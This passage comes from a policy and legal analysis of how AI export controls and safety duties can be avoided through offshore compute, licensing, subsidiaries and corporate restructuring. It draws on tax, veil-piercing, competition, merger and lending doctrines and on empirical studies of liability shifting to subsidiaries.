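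By November 2025, it was common for Chinese technology companies to train AI models offshore. The Irish Times' *China’s tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips*, a reprinted *Financial Times* report, reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest language models in South-East Asian data centres. They typically leased space in centres that non-Chinese companies owned and ran. Offshore training had grown steadily since April, when the US restricted sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia made for the Chinese market.

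The Biden administration wrote the AI Diffusion Rule to close this gap, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. One data-centre operator in Singapore described the leases as "all legally compliant". Some arrangements involved an intermediary. The *Business Times* cites a *New York Times* report that Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in the Malaysian state of Johor owned by YTL, a third company.

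The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the data-centre rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, regulates the use of advanced chips regardless of who owns them. It applies even if a Chinese company gets the computing power indirectly, so in cases like Speedmatrix, using a middleman no longer avoids the restrictions.

Under the rule, a data centre that bought its chips for local customers also needs a licence if it later starts supplying large amounts of computing power to Chinese customers. Centres that were already doing so have 90 days from the effective date, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence, or they risk losing access to future exports. Commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for an online shop or videos for a social network, are exempt.

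That exemption could be hard to police. ByteDance might rent 5,000 chips to recommend videos and then use some of them to train a language model. The data centre would need a licence for the new use, but it might not notice the change unless it monitored what its customer was running.

A customer might also divide its work among data centres. The threshold, about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, applies to a single data centre or to a group of "linked" ones. According to Morrison Foerster, centres are linked if they are networked to share resources and work as a unified whole. Ten separate centres could each rent 700 chips to the same Chinese company, 7,000 in total, without any of them reaching the threshold. The company would probably have to connect the centres to train one large model, and they would then count as linked. It could serve a finished model without connecting them, since each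 centre could run its own copy.

Early signs suggest that the rule has affected a trade that an ownership test had left untouched for years. The Business Times reported in late November that Moonshot expected the gap between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all its overseas computing power. The price of renting one of Nvidia's B300 chips had fallen by 7% since the end of October, to $7.19 an hour, and Asian data centres were looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones. But prices fall for many reasons, and a week is too short to judge a rule.

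A rule limiting who could hold L's weights would have the same weakness as a rule limiting who could buy chips. H's customers can use almost everything T's model can do without ever receiving a copy of it. A safety law should therefore deal separately with companies that hold the weights and companies that only send requests.

The November rule that formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule also deleted the US export classification for AI model weights, which removed one possible tool for the first group. Other export restrictions might still apply if L sent its weights to a listed company.

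### Licensing in place of ownership

TikTok's American business shows how a licence can preserve a connection that an ownership limit was meant to end. A 2024 US law required ByteDance to give up control of the app in the United States or see it banned. The law treats a company as controlled by a foreign adversary if owners from countries such as China hold at least 20% of it or direct it. In January 2026 a new joint venture took over the American app. ByteDance reportedly kept 19.9% of the venture and licensed its recommendation algorithm to it, and the venture was to retrain the algorithm on American users' data.

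Besides limiting ownership, the law required the president to determine that the sale ruled out any continuing operational relationship with ByteDance, including cooperation on running the algorithm. President Trump approved the arrangement in September 2025. Supporters could argue that the venture needs no cooperation because it runs its own copy of the algorithm, which is plausible if ByteDance handed over everything needed to retrain and repair it. If the venture still depends on ByteDance for updates, ByteDance has much more influence than its 19.9% stake suggests.

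T is in much the same position as the venture. L owns none of T, so every ownership test would treat the two as unrelated. But if T can't fix a serious fault without new weights from L, L has a good deal of power over T's product. A regulator could learn more about that power from the licence than from T's share register.

In 2023 Ford announced a battery plant in Marshall, Michigan, that would use technology licensed from the Chinese battery maker CATL. Ford would own the plant outright, so a limit on Chinese ownership would not have excluded the plant from federal subsidies. Critics objected that public money would still support a business built on CATL's know-how.

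Congress responded in July 2025 with an "effective control" test for battery makers' tax credits. The test covers contracts, including licences, as well as shares. Relevant factors include whether the licensor can direct production or choose the plant's suppliers, and whether it has handed over enough technical knowledge for the plant to operate without the licensor's help.

A safety law could apply those two questions to model licences. If L can veto T's releases or decide what data T trains on, L has some responsibility for the result. If T has L's weights and test results and can do the work alone, T can reasonably carry the duties for its version. This test would be slower to apply than a percentage because somebody has to read each contract, and companies would soon learn to write contracts that got them the result they wanted. L might also keep a right to block unsafe releases purely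 as a precaution, and a law that treated this sensible term as control would encourage L to give it up.

A 50% ownership rule would not cover Meta's June 2025 deal with Scale AI, a data-preparation company. Meta took a 49% stake, and Scale's founder and chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to lead AI work at Meta. Google also paid Character Technologies and hired its founders, without buying the company.

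Meta should not necessarily owe safety duties for Scale's work, because Scale could be quite independent of Meta in its daily business, and its other customers would want it to be. Conversely, if L's leading researchers moved to another company that had licensed L's weights, L might no longer be able to test or repair its own model. A rule based on shares would still apply as before, because L's shareholders would not have changed.

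### The whole market or a simple line?

The Atlantic Council thinks rules based on named companies and countries will keep failing, as they did with commercial spyware. In 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement on exports of arms and sensitive technology, extended it to spyware. Some countries never joined and others enforced the controls loosely, so sellers moved. After export controls restricted QuaDream, an Israeli spyware company, it set up a subsidiary outside Israel to reach European customers. The Council's study of the spyware market from 1992 to 2024 found that sellers did this systematically.

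The Council therefore proposes that governments regulate subsidiaries, resellers and investors as one market. Every company in the chain of AI resellers and business customers would have to disclose its true owners. Regulators would also track people, such as the officers and controlling owners of restricted companies, so that they couldn't shed their record by using a new company name. The Council suggests expanding the Affiliates Rule as a start, screening American investment in offensive AI abroad, and working with allies so that restricted buyers can't go elsewhere.

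The comparison with spyware is persuasive for subsidiaries, since the Singapore sales followed the same pattern. It is weaker for the rest of the chain, because the spyware trade consists of a fairly small number of specialised companies, while American developers sell AI to millions of customers, most of whom present no special risk. If every small business that bought access through H had to prove who owned it, H would collect a great deal of paperwork on ordinary businesses such as bakeries and dental practices.

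When BIS adopted the Affiliates Rule, it argued for a simpler ownership threshold. Exporters already had to apply the Treasury's 50% rule, and data companies already sold them the necessary ownership information. BIS expected a familiar threshold to be easier to follow than a new, lower one. It could still list an affiliate by name if listed companies owned less than half of it, so the threshold did not have to cover every case. But BIS was not sure that 50% was right, and asked for comments on whether the threshold should be lower.

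A simple ownership cutoff also lets a developer focus on the few customers that look suspicious. Under the Council's approach, the developer might have to investigate every investor and former executive and still not know whether the government would agree with its conclusions.

The two positions are partly compatible because disclosure and restriction can differ in scope. A law could require companies along the chain to disclose their owners once they held a powerful model's weights or bought very large amounts of access, and still use a fixed ownership percentage to decide most cases. In the example, T and H would both have to disclose their owners, but H's ordinary customers would not. Such a law would have revealed the Singapore subsidiaries' parents at once, but the government would still have had to decide whether to let OpenAI and Google serve them.

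## How do courts and regulators look past legal form?

Courts and regulators can disregard a transaction that changed nothing except how a law applied, or hold a parent company responsible for what it did in its subsidiary's business. The tests come from tax, company, competition and lending law, and defendants have won cases under most of them. If P reorganised its group to shed L's safety duties, a court would have to borrow a test from these fields unless the AI law had its own anti-avoidance rule, a provision for disregarding steps taken to escape a law.

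### Tax: did the transaction do anything?

The leading U.S. case is the Supreme Court's *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935). Evelyn Gregory owned a company that held 1,000 shares in another business, and she wanted to sell those shares for her own profit. If her company had given them to her directly, she would have owed tax on a dividend. Instead, on 18 September 1928 she set up a new company, Averill. Three days later her old company transferred the shares to Averill, and on 24 September Averill dissolved and passed them to her. She sold them for $133,333.33 and reported a capital gain of $76,007.88, on which she owed much less tax.

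Each step matched the statute's definition of a corporate reorganisation. The Court agreed that people may arrange their affairs to pay less tax, and said that Gregory's motive would not matter if there had been a real reorganisation. But Averill existed for six days and never did any business. The Court held that Congress had meant reorganisations of a business, and that these steps were only a roundabout way of giving Gregory the shares.

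Under Gregory, the deciding fact would be whether a company that P placed between itself and L did any work of its own. A holding company that existed for a week while L released a model would resemble Averill, but a sister company with its own researchers and customers would not, even if P had set it up to escape a safety law.

Under the step-transaction doctrine, courts also treat separate steps as one transaction if the parties planned them as one. Some courts require a binding commitment to take the later step. Others require only that the parties intended the final result from the start, or that the first step would have been pointless without the rest.

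Courts treated two similar purchases by McDonald's differently. In each, restaurant owners swapped their restaurants for McDonald's shares and sold most of the shares within a year. In 1982 a federal appeals court treated one swap and the later sale as a single transaction because the owners had planned the sale before the swap. In Penrod v. Commissioner (1987), the Tax Court treated the swap and sale as separate because it found that the owners had decided to sell only after the swap.

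Suppose P sold control of L in December, L released a model as a small developer in January, and P bought control back in February. The case would depend on whether P already planned to buy L back when it sold.

### Frank Lyon: a strange deal that survived

In Frank Lyon Co. v. United States (1978, opinion on FindLaw), the Supreme Court respected the form of a transaction that looked much like a disguised loan. Worthen, a bank in Little Rock, Arkansas, wanted a new headquarters, but state law capped the interest it could offer investors, and banking regulators would not let it put so much money into a building. So it sold the building during construction to the Frank Lyon Company, a home furnishings distributor, and rented it back.

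Lyon put in $500,000 and borrowed $7.14 million from an insurer. Worthen's rent over 25 years came to about $15 million, exactly what Lyon owed the insurer over the same period. Worthen could also buy the building back by taking over the remaining debt and returning Lyon's $500,000 with 6% interest. The tax authority concluded that Lyon had merely lent the bank $500,000 and refused to let Lyon deduct the building's depreciation and the interest on the loan.

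The Supreme Court ruled for Lyon. Lyon alone was liable for the loan, which was nearly twice its shareholders' equity of $3.8 million, so it could have been in serious trouble if Worthen had failed. Federal regulators had insisted on an independent owner, and several other investors had competed for the deal. The government also stood to lose little revenue, because Worthen could have claimed the same depreciation if it had kept the building.

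Justice Stevens dissented. He thought the bank was the real owner because it could take the building on any of several dates by repaying what others had lent, whatever the building was worth by then. His view better describes who would gain if the building rose in value, but the majority was right that Lyon had taken a real risk.

If a fund bought 51% of L from P, a court following Frank Lyon would ask whether the fund would lose its own money if L failed. If P had promised to buy the shares back at cost, the fund would look more like the investors in the controlled foreign corporation cases.

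The ruling also gives P a useful argument. Worthen brought in Lyon because of limits in banking law, and the Court accepted this as a genuine reason for the deal under tax law. P could likewise claim that it sold part of L to satisfy another regulator and that losing its safety duties was a side effect.

### The economic substance test

In 2010 Congress wrote a test of this kind into section 7701(o) of the tax code. *Economic Substance Has Drawn Renewed IRS Attention* (Preng, Webber and Vasquez, 2026) describes its two parts. The transaction must meaningfully change the taxpayer's economic position, apart from the effect on federal income tax, and the taxpayer must have a substantial purpose other than saving that tax. A taxpayer who fails either part owes a 20% penalty, or 40% if it did not adequately disclose the transaction, and good faith is generally no defence.

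Davis Polk's *Divided 10th Circuit affirms district court economic substance doctrine* describes a recent case involving the kind of reshuffling within a group that P might try. The 2017 tax reform created a deduction for certain foreign dividends and a new tax on some foreign income, but the two had different starting dates. In 2018 Liberty Global, a telecommunications company, used this gap by carrying out a four-step restructuring among its own companies, called Project Soy. The restructuring generated $2.4 billion of foreign earnings for tax purposes, according to Covington's *Tenth Circuit Grants US Win on Economic Substance* (2026). The refund at stake was $110 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *Liberty Global $110 Million Tax Plan Fails Substance Test* (2026).

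The Treasury had issued regulations to close the gap, but a district court found them invalid because the Treasury had not asked for public comment first. The government won anyway under the economic substance test. Liberty Global had conceded that three of the four steps served no substantial purpose except tax, but argued that each step was an ordinary business transaction to which the test did not apply. In April 2026 a federal appeals court rejected this argument two to one, looking at the restructuring as a whole.

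The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) lost in Summa Holdings v. Commissioner (2017), which concerned an export company and a type of retirement account, both of which Congress had created to give tax benefits. The appeals court held that Congress had designed both to be "all form and no substance", so the IRS could not object when a taxpayer used them that way. P could similarly argue that if legislators set a safety law's fixed ownership threshold at 50% because it was simple, they accepted that a company owning 49% would be free of the duty.

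If the two-part test were applied to safety duties, the result would depend on whether P's reorganisation changed who directs, funds and profits from L, and whether P had a substantial reason to reorganise besides the safety law.

### Piercing the corporate veil

To collect L's debts from P, a claimant would usually ask a court to "pierce the corporate veil", which means disregarding the legal separation between a company and its shareholder. American states word the test differently, but most require a court to find both that the owner controlled the company so completely that it had no real independence, and that respecting the separation would lead to fraud or injustice.

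The second requirement, injustice, matters even when the owner and the company are obviously not separate. In Sea-Land Services v. Pepper Source (1991), a shipping company could not collect a debt from a business whose owner, Gerald Marchese, had paid his personal bills from his companies' accounts. The appeals court agreed that he and the companies were effectively one. But every claimant who wants to pierce the veil has an unpaid debt, so the court sent the case back for evidence of some further injustice, and Sea-Land eventually won.

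Walkovszky v. Carlton (1966) had the opposite outcome. A New York taxi owner had divided his fleet among ten companies, each with two cabs and the minimum insurance the law required. The state's highest court ruled that a man injured by one of the cabs could not hold the owner personally liable merely because the fleet was split up and thinly insured, though he could amend his complaint with better allegations.

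Robert Thompson (1991) found that courts pierced the veil in about 40% of some 1,600 cases, and never against the shareholders of a publicly traded company. Peter Oh (2010) found a rate of nearly half in a sample of about 2,900 cases. John Matheson (2009) looked only at parents and subsidiaries and found a rate of about 20%. His figure is the best guide to P's position.

These figures cover only claims that someone thought worth taking to a decision. Lawyers drop many weak claims and parent companies settle some strong ones, so none of the figures measures the chance that a typical victim of L would recover money from P.

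The most important fact would be whether P treated L's money as its own. If L kept separate accounts, had a working board and started with enough capital for its business, P would probably win, even though L could not pay for a $300 million accident.

### When the parent runs the plant itself

A parent company can also be liable for its own conduct, without a court piercing the corporate veil. The Supreme Court distinguished this direct liability from liability through veil piercing in United States v. Bestfoods (1998).

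In 1965 CPC, later renamed Bestfoods, set up a subsidiary called Ott to buy a chemical plant in Michigan. Ott polluted the site until CPC sold it in 1972. After the next owner went bankrupt, state officials found thousands of leaking and even exploding drums of waste. Federal law made anyone who had operated the plant liable for the clean-up, which would cost tens of millions of dollars.

A trial judge held CPC liable because it owned all of its subsidiary, Ott, and had put its own officials in charge there. The Supreme Court rejected that reasoning. A judge had to look at the parent's dealings with the plant, not with the subsidiary, and ask whether the parent had managed the handling of waste or decisions about environmental rules. Courts presume that people who hold jobs at both companies act for the subsidiary when they do its work.

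But one CPC official, G.R.D. Williams, had no job at Ott and so could only have been acting for CPC. The trial judge had found that Williams gave orders about Ott's answers to regulators. The Supreme Court sent the case back for a closer look at whether this went beyond a parent's ordinary oversight.

According to *U.S. v. Bestfoods Postscript* (Cannon and Michaels, 2003), the court decided in 2001 that CPC's environmental director had only been overseeing a subsidiary, Ott. The director had advised Ott to delay spending on pollution control and not to tell regulators about an expensive treatment option. Ott followed neither piece of advice, and the director never visited the plant. The court also decided that CPC's power to approve large capital expenditures was only oversight.

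The government won against another parent company, Kayser-Roth. One of its officers, who had no position at the subsidiary, made the main decisions on environmental compliance there and chose to use the chemical that caused the contamination.

If courts applied Bestfoods to AI, parent company P would avoid liability if it only approved subsidiary L's annual budget and set general policies. P could be liable if its own staff decided which tests L ran, or ordered L to release a model over the objections of L's safety team. This is a fair line between investing and managing, but it gives a parent a reason to stay ignorant of its subsidiary's safety problems. Later research linked the ruling to more pollution from subsidiaries' plants.

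### English parent companies

English courts can use negligence law to hold parent companies liable for harm involving their subsidiaries. In Vedanta Resources v Lungowe (2019), about 1,800 Zambian villagers sued the owner of a copper mine and its British parent, Vedanta, alleging that the mine had poisoned their water. The UK Supreme Court held that Vedanta might owe them a duty of care, depending on how far it had taken over, supervised or advised on the running of the mine. Vedanta's published reports had stressed its oversight of environmental standards at its subsidiaries. The court also said that a parent might be liable if it claimed to supervise a subsidiary but failed to do so.

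Okpabi v Royal Dutch Shell (2021) concerned oil spills from pipelines in Nigeria. The Court of Appeal had stopped the claim, partly because it thought standards issued to a whole group could not make the parent responsible for one subsidiary's work. The Supreme Court disagreed and let the claim continue. There was evidence that Shell organised its management by lines of business that cut across its separate companies.

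Both rulings settled only that the claimants had an arguable case. In AAA v Unilever (2018), Kenyan tea workers sued after attackers targeted their plantation during election violence, but they failed to establish an arguable case. The Court of Appeal found that the Kenyan subsidiary had planned for such crises itself, without relevant advice from Unilever.

An English court would therefore examine whether P shared in decisions about testing and releasing L's models, or told the public that it did. A parent that published a safety framework for its whole group would be easier to sue than one that published nothing. P's lawyers might advise it to publish less, which would be bad if customers and regulators relied on such documents.

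### Competition law: the presumption of control

EU competition law applies to an "undertaking", which can be several companies that act as one economic unit. When a subsidiary in that unit breaks the rules, the European Commission can also fine its parent company, without showing that the parent took part.

The European Court of Justice's *Akzo Nobel & Ors v Commission* (2009) concerned a cartel in choline chloride, a vitamin used in animal feed. Akzo Nobel, the parent of a Dutch chemicals group, had not joined the cartel, but it owned all the shares in the subsidiaries that had. The Commission fined the group €20.99 million and made the parent liable for all of it, and the Court upheld the decision. According to European Sources Online, the Court ruled that full ownership alone is enough to presume that the parent had a decisive influence over the subsidiary. The parent must then prove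 that the subsidiary acted independently.

Including the parent can also raise the maximum fine, which is 10% of the undertaking's worldwide turnover. Akzo Nobel's turnover was €13 billion, so the maximum was €1.3 billion. Under a similar rule for AI, the maximum would be $4 million if a regulator could count only L's revenue, but $200 million if it could count P's.

Parent companies have found the presumption very hard to rebut. Caveng (2011), in *Parental liability presumption rebutal*, reports that no company had rebutted it with evidence before June 2011. That month, a court annulled a Commission decision against Air Liquide. The company had shown that its subsidiary had separate management and its own commercial departments and strategic projects, and the Commission had replied only that this was not sufficient. The court faulted the Commission for not explaining why, but did not decide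 whether the subsidiary was independent. *The Akzo presumption* (2018), a dissertation, examines whether the presumption is rebuttable only in theory. It also argues that the idea of a single economic unit can't determine which company should be liable.

The European Court of Justice has also extended liability from parent to subsidiary. Sumal, a Spanish company, had bought two trucks from Daimler's Spanish subsidiary while Daimler was fixing prices with 14 other truck makers. Sumal sought €22,204.35 from the subsidiary, although the European Commission had fined only the parent. *Judgment in Case C-882/19 Sumal* (2021) allowed such a claim if parent and subsidiary formed an economic unit and the subsidiary's business had a specific link to the infringement. Daimler's subsidiary would have that link if it sold the kind of truck covered by the cartel.

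Because P owns all of L, the presumption would apply, and P would have to prove that L acted independently. If P owned only 49%, the regulator would have to prove P's influence over L. Under the Sumal test, a sister company that sold L's model might also have to pay for P's violation, but a supermarket chain in the same group would not.

The presumption reverses the burden of proof in American veil piercing, where the claimant has to prove that the parent dominated the subsidiary. This suits a regulator that can't see inside a group, but it is hard on a parent that leaves its subsidiary alone, because the parent has to prove that it gave no instructions.

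### Mergers: devices for avoidance

In the United States, companies must notify the government before large mergers and wait for a review. Under the Federal Trade Commission's rule *16 CFR § 801.90* (2010), the government disregards any transaction or device that companies use to avoid this duty and applies the law to the substance of the deal.

In the rule's own example, a company wants to sell twenty hardware stores for more than $50 million, which would require notification. The parties instead sign five contracts, each selling four stores for $12 million, and complete them on five successive days. The rule treats the five contracts as one sale.

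Canon used a more elaborate structure when it bought Toshiba's medical equipment business in 2016. Toshiba needed the money by the end of its financial year, before the merger review could finish. According to the FTC, Toshiba sold all the voting shares to a specially created company for $900, and at the same time sold Canon one non-voting share and a set of options for roughly $6 billion. Neither sale required notification on its own. But the new company would later give up its shares for a fixed fee, so only Canon stood to gain or lose from the business. Canon and Toshiba each paid $2.5 million to settle, about 0.04% of the purchase price.

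FTC staff say the test is whether the benefit that motivated the structure came from avoiding or delaying the filing. Toshiba's need for cash was legitimate, but the company got the cash early only because it did not wait for the review. If a structure brings an unrelated benefit, such as a tax saving, and avoids the filing only by chance, the rule does not apply.

The rule also doesn't cover deals that are actually below the notification threshold, so a company can deliberately buy just less than that amount without breaking it. An AI law with similar wording could treat training split between laboratories A and B as one run, like the five contracts for the hardware stores. It would not cover a developer that actually trains ten separate models, each with fewer than 10^26 operations.

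A dispute about AI chips has tested how far the rule extends. In December 2025 NVIDIA paid $20 billion for a non-exclusive licence to the technology of Groq, a chip designer, and hired Groq's chief executive and main engineers. NVIDIA did not file a notification, and in March 2026 Senators Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal suggested that the deal might have been structured to avoid filing one.

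*When Is a Transaction That Avoids HSR a Transaction for Avoidance* (2026), by the law firm HSF Kramer, argues that Groq's licensing and hiring deal was not a transaction for avoidance. The FTC has long held that a non-exclusive licence is not an asset under the merger rules, and the rules do not cover hiring. Groq still runs a business and can license its technology to others. Past avoidance cases involved hidden agents, payment before review or shares that changed hands again afterwards, and the firm finds none of these here. It accepts that the avoidance rule might apply if the seller dissolved after granting the licence, because the licence would then be exclusive in practice.

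HSF Kramer is probably right about the current rule. The senators' better argument is that a licence to Groq's technology is worth much less to other companies now that the engineers have left. But even if the government looked at the substance of the deal, it would need to find something in it that merger law covers. The same would apply if P bought access to a laboratory's model and hired its researchers.

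If P sold most of L, the result under a merger-style rule would depend on whether P still stood to gain or lose from L's business. Canon was in that position with the company it was buying when it had paid almost the full price but did not yet own any votes.

### Lending: who is the true lender?

Many American states cap interest rates, but a bank can generally charge out-of-state customers the rates its home state allows. Some finance companies therefore partner with a bank in a permissive state. The bank makes the loan in its own name and sells it to the finance company a few days later. Courts that apply a "true lender" test may treat the finance company as the lender, so that the borrower's state can enforce its cap.

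West Virginia's attorney general sued CashCall, a California company that worked this way with a small bank in South Dakota. In CashCall v. Morrisey (2014), the state's highest court upheld a ruling that CashCall was the true lender because it had the predominant economic interest in the loans. CashCall bought the loans within days and had promised to cover the bank's losses, so the bank risked very little.

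Other judges have relied on the paperwork. In Beechum v. Navient Solutions (2016), students claimed that the bank named as their lender was a front for another company. A federal court in California dismissed the case because the paperwork showed that a bank had made the loans, and state law exempted banks from the interest cap.

In October 2020 a federal bank regulator replaced the test with a fixed rule. A bank was the true lender if the loan agreement named it as lender or if it funded the loan. The rule was easy to apply, but a finance company could satisfy it just by naming a bank as the lender in the loan agreement. Congress repealed the rule in June 2021, so courts still differ on how to identify the true lender.

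This test suits the European problem of a group that markets its model through a small company with no engineers. The outcome would depend on whether P paid for L's training run, covered the losses and took the profits while another company put its name on the model.

### The case for open-ended standards

In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), Harvard law professor Louis Kaplow compared rules, whose meaning legislators decide before people act, with standards, whose meaning a court decides afterwards. A speed limit is a rule, and a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard. A rule takes more work to write but less to apply, so it suits conduct that happens often. A standard makes more sense for rare and varied conduct, because legislators would waste effort working out answers that people might never need.

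On this view, an open-ended test suits the few companies that train frontier models, whose corporate structures differ widely. It suits fine-tuners much less well, because tens of thousands of them need an answer and most can't afford a legal opinion.

David Weisbach argues in *Formalism in the Tax Law* (1999) that legislators can normally ignore odd cases because such cases seldom come up. They can't do this in tax, because if a rule gets an odd case wrong, advisers will widely sell transactions that exploit the mistake. Legislators who rely only on rules therefore have to keep adding more, which makes the law very complicated. If they back up the rules with a general anti-avoidance standard, they can keep the rules simple. The spread of nonbank banks after one small change to a definition supports his point.

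### What the standards cost

Looking past legal form makes the law less certain. The Senate Finance Committee's *Economic Substance Doctrine* notes that detailed tax rules let people calculate what they owe with reasonable accuracy, while court-made doctrines can deny a benefit to someone who followed those rules literally. After the Liberty Global ruling, Alston & Bird (2026) warned that companies still had no test for when the economic substance doctrine is relevant. In August, the full Tenth Circuit declined to rehear the case, *Liberty Global, Inc. v. United States* (2026). Judge Allison Eid, who dissented along with two colleagues, wrote that the ruling left too much to courts and the government. Agencies can also change their positions: FTC staff advised in 2003 that special dividends could never be devices for avoiding a merger filing, but the FTC has since withdrawn that advice.

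A company may learn little from a decided case. In *Frank Lyon*, the majority listed more than twenty facts in Lyon's favour without saying how many of them another company would need to get the same result.

These decisions also take years. More than six years passed between Gregory's sale and the Supreme Court's ruling, and the Bestfoods litigation ran from 1989 to at least 2001. The delay matters less in tax, because a court can still order the taxpayer to pay the tax it owed, with interest. But if a court decides after a model's release that P should have tested it, the ruling comes too late for P to test it before release. An AI regulator that relied on such a standard would need the power to decide before release which company had to do the testing.

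Finally, some of the tests depend on a company's reasons, and companies can prepare evidence of those. Preng and colleagues advise taxpayers to record their non-tax purposes when planning a transaction. Under a safety law, a careful parent would likewise record in its board minutes that it moved L's researchers to a sister company for efficiency. If P's executives ordered the release of L's model, P would find that harder to disguise, because L's staff would have received the order.

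## Do companies use subsidiaries to escape the cost of harm?

Some companies do, and there is good evidence that subsidiaries pollute more when their parents have stronger protection from liability. Proving that a company created a subsidiary to avoid liability is much harder, because nearly every large company has subsidiaries and most of them have other uses. The evidence comes from chemical plants, oil tankers and oil wells, and none of it concerns AI.

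### The judgment-proof problem

A company is judgment-proof if it can't pay all the damages a court might award against it. If a subsidiary with $10 million in assets causes $1 billion of harm, it bears at most 1% of the loss. As Shavell showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), such a company has too little reason to be careful and may take on dangerous work that nobody should do.

Suppose the chance of an accident is 1%, and a $1 million safety measure would halve it. The measure prevents an expected loss of $5 million (0.5% of $1 billion), so it is well worth the price. But it saves the subsidiary only $50,000 (0.5% of $10 million), so the subsidiary won't pay for it.

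The problem is less severe under negligence law than under strict liability. The measure only halves the company's expected payments under strict liability, but it removes them under negligence law if a court would accept it as reasonable care.

| Company's assets | What the measure saves it under strict liability | What the measure saves it under negligence | Will it spend $1 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
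| $10 million | $50,000 | $100,000 | No |
| $150 million | $750,000 | $1.5 million | Only under negligence |
| $1 billion | $5 million | $10 million | Yes |

The EU's new product liability rules impose strict liability. By this reasoning, they give a thinly funded AI company less incentive to be careful than negligence law would, if victims could prove carelessness.

### Insurance, capital and parent liability

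Compulsory insurance could change the subsidiary's decision. If the subsidiary had to insure against the full $1 billion and the insurer charged the expected loss, the premium would be $10 million without the safety measure and $5 million with it. The subsidiary would then spend $1 million on the measure to save $5 million on the premium. It would not buy this insurance voluntarily, because 99% of the premium would cover losses it would never have to pay.

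This works only if the insurer can check what the company does. Shavell gives the example of an electric utility worth $200 million that must carry $1 billion of insurance for a nuclear plant. If the insurer can't tell how well the utility trains its staff, the utility may spend less on training than it would with its own $200 million at risk. An AI insurer would have a similar difficulty, since it could more easily confirm that L had bought secure servers than judge how thoroughly L had tested a model.

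A minimum capital rule would make the company put more of its own money at risk. In the example, $200 million would be enough under strict liability. But Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, warns that such rules can exclude companies that ought to be in business. A small company might easily be able to pay the expected cost of its accidents but not the cost of the worst one.

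If the parent were liable, its assets would also be available to pay for the harm. A parent with more than $1 billion would compare the $1 million cost of the safety measure with the full $5 million benefit and tell its subsidiary to buy it. No insurer would have to monitor the subsidiary, but the parent would need enough control over the subsidiary to make it comply.

A government can also require the measure. The company's wealth then matters less, but the regulator has to know which measure to require. Fines don't fully solve the problem, because a company with $10 million loses the same amount whether it is fined $10 million or $100 million.

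### Small firms and single-ship companies

Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, found that between 1967 and 1980 the number of small firms in hazardous American industries grew faster than the general trend would predict. They link this to changes in liability rules in the early 1970s. A worker exposed to a dangerous substance may not fall ill for decades, so a large company could hand the dangerous stage of production to a small firm that might no longer exist when the worker sued.

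In 1991 the law professors Hansmann and Kraakman cited the study in *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* as evidence that avoiding liability was the main motive for a very large proportion of these new firms. That claim is too strong because the study, as they acknowledge, doesn't separate subsidiaries from independent firms. Some of the new firms may have been specialists that could handle dangerous materials more cheaply or safely than a large manufacturer.

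The intent is clearer in oil shipping. The US Oil Pollution Act of 1990 effectively removed the dollar limits on liability for spills. *The Judgment Proof Opportunity* (Van 't Veld, Rausser and Simon, 1997) describes how the industry reacted. Some shippers prepared to divide their fleets into companies that each owned one ship and little else. Shell announced that it would carry less oil to the United States in its own vessels, and one Texas trader offered to own refiners' oil during the voyage for a fee of at least 10 cents a barrel.

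Single-ship companies owned 29.6% of the ocean-going tankers in US trade in 1980 and 45.5% in 1991. Most of that period came before the Act, so the Act can't explain all of the increase.

Brooks (2002) found in *Liability and Organizational Choice* that oil companies contracted out less after the Exxon Valdez spill of 1989 increased their exposure to liability. Brooks argues that a contractor with nothing to lose may be so careless that it creates more liability than it removes. This is consistent with the figures on single-ship companies, because a shipowner that puts each tanker in its own company can still choose the crew and maintain the ship, while an oil company that hires an outside contractor gives up much of that control. In an AI group, P's ownership of L is like the shipowner's arrangement, and L's licence to T is like the oil company's.

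### What happened after Bestfoods

*The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2021) provides the strongest evidence, using the Supreme Court's 1998 Bestfoods ruling as a natural experiment. Before the ruling, federal appeals courts disagreed about when a parent had to pay to clean up an insolvent subsidiary's pollution. Some held parents liable if they controlled the subsidiary or merely had the power to, while others required claimants to pierce the corporate veil. Bestfoods rejected the broader tests, so parents gained protection where courts had used them, and little changed elsewhere.

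Akey and Appel used emissions data from 1994 to 2003 for plants belonging to 6,953 parent companies. About half the plants were in regions where parents gained protection. They compared plants in different regions that had the same owner or used the same chemicals.

In the five years after the ruling, plants whose parent companies had gained protection increased their toxic ground pollution by 5% to 9% relative to other plants. The increase was about 17% for subsidiaries of publicly traded companies.

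Output and employment at the plants barely changed, but the plants became less likely to modify their equipment and processes to reduce waste. Estimates of this drop range from about 15% to 35%. Akey and Appel reasonably infer that companies invested less in preventing pollution, although the data show only whether a plant took such steps, not how much it spent on them.

Several checks support the result. Plants without a parent company did not pollute more, so a regional change in the economy or in public attitudes is an unlikely cause. Air and water pollution, which the clean-up law seldom dealt with, did not clearly change. The increase was concentrated in subsidiaries that were slow to pay their suppliers, which fits the theory because a parent's protection from liability matters only if the subsidiary can't pay.

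The study has limits. Plants report their own emissions, and nearly 85% of the records show no ground pollution. The study also measures how companies ran subsidiaries they already owned, so it can't show why they created them.

### Taxes, financing and other reasons for subsidiaries

Lee and Bansal's *Sweeping it under the rug* (2024) mapped 7,400 American sites owned by the 67 largest US chemical groups and found that heavily polluting sites tended to be lower in the corporate hierarchy, in subsidiaries of subsidiaries. Each additional layer of subsidiaries was associated with 39% higher toxic emissions, according to the Strategic Management Society's *New Study Suggests Major Chemical Corporations Hide Most Polluting Activities in Subsidiaries*.

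Tax could explain some of the layers of subsidiaries. A 1986 reform ended the tax on capital that subsidiaries transferred to their parents, and companies then organised more of their business through subsidiaries. By the early 2000s, 85% of the 500 largest US companies had several layers. Subsidiaries can also make it easier to finance a business separately from the rest of the group. A group that buys a chemical company may also simply keep it as a separate company.

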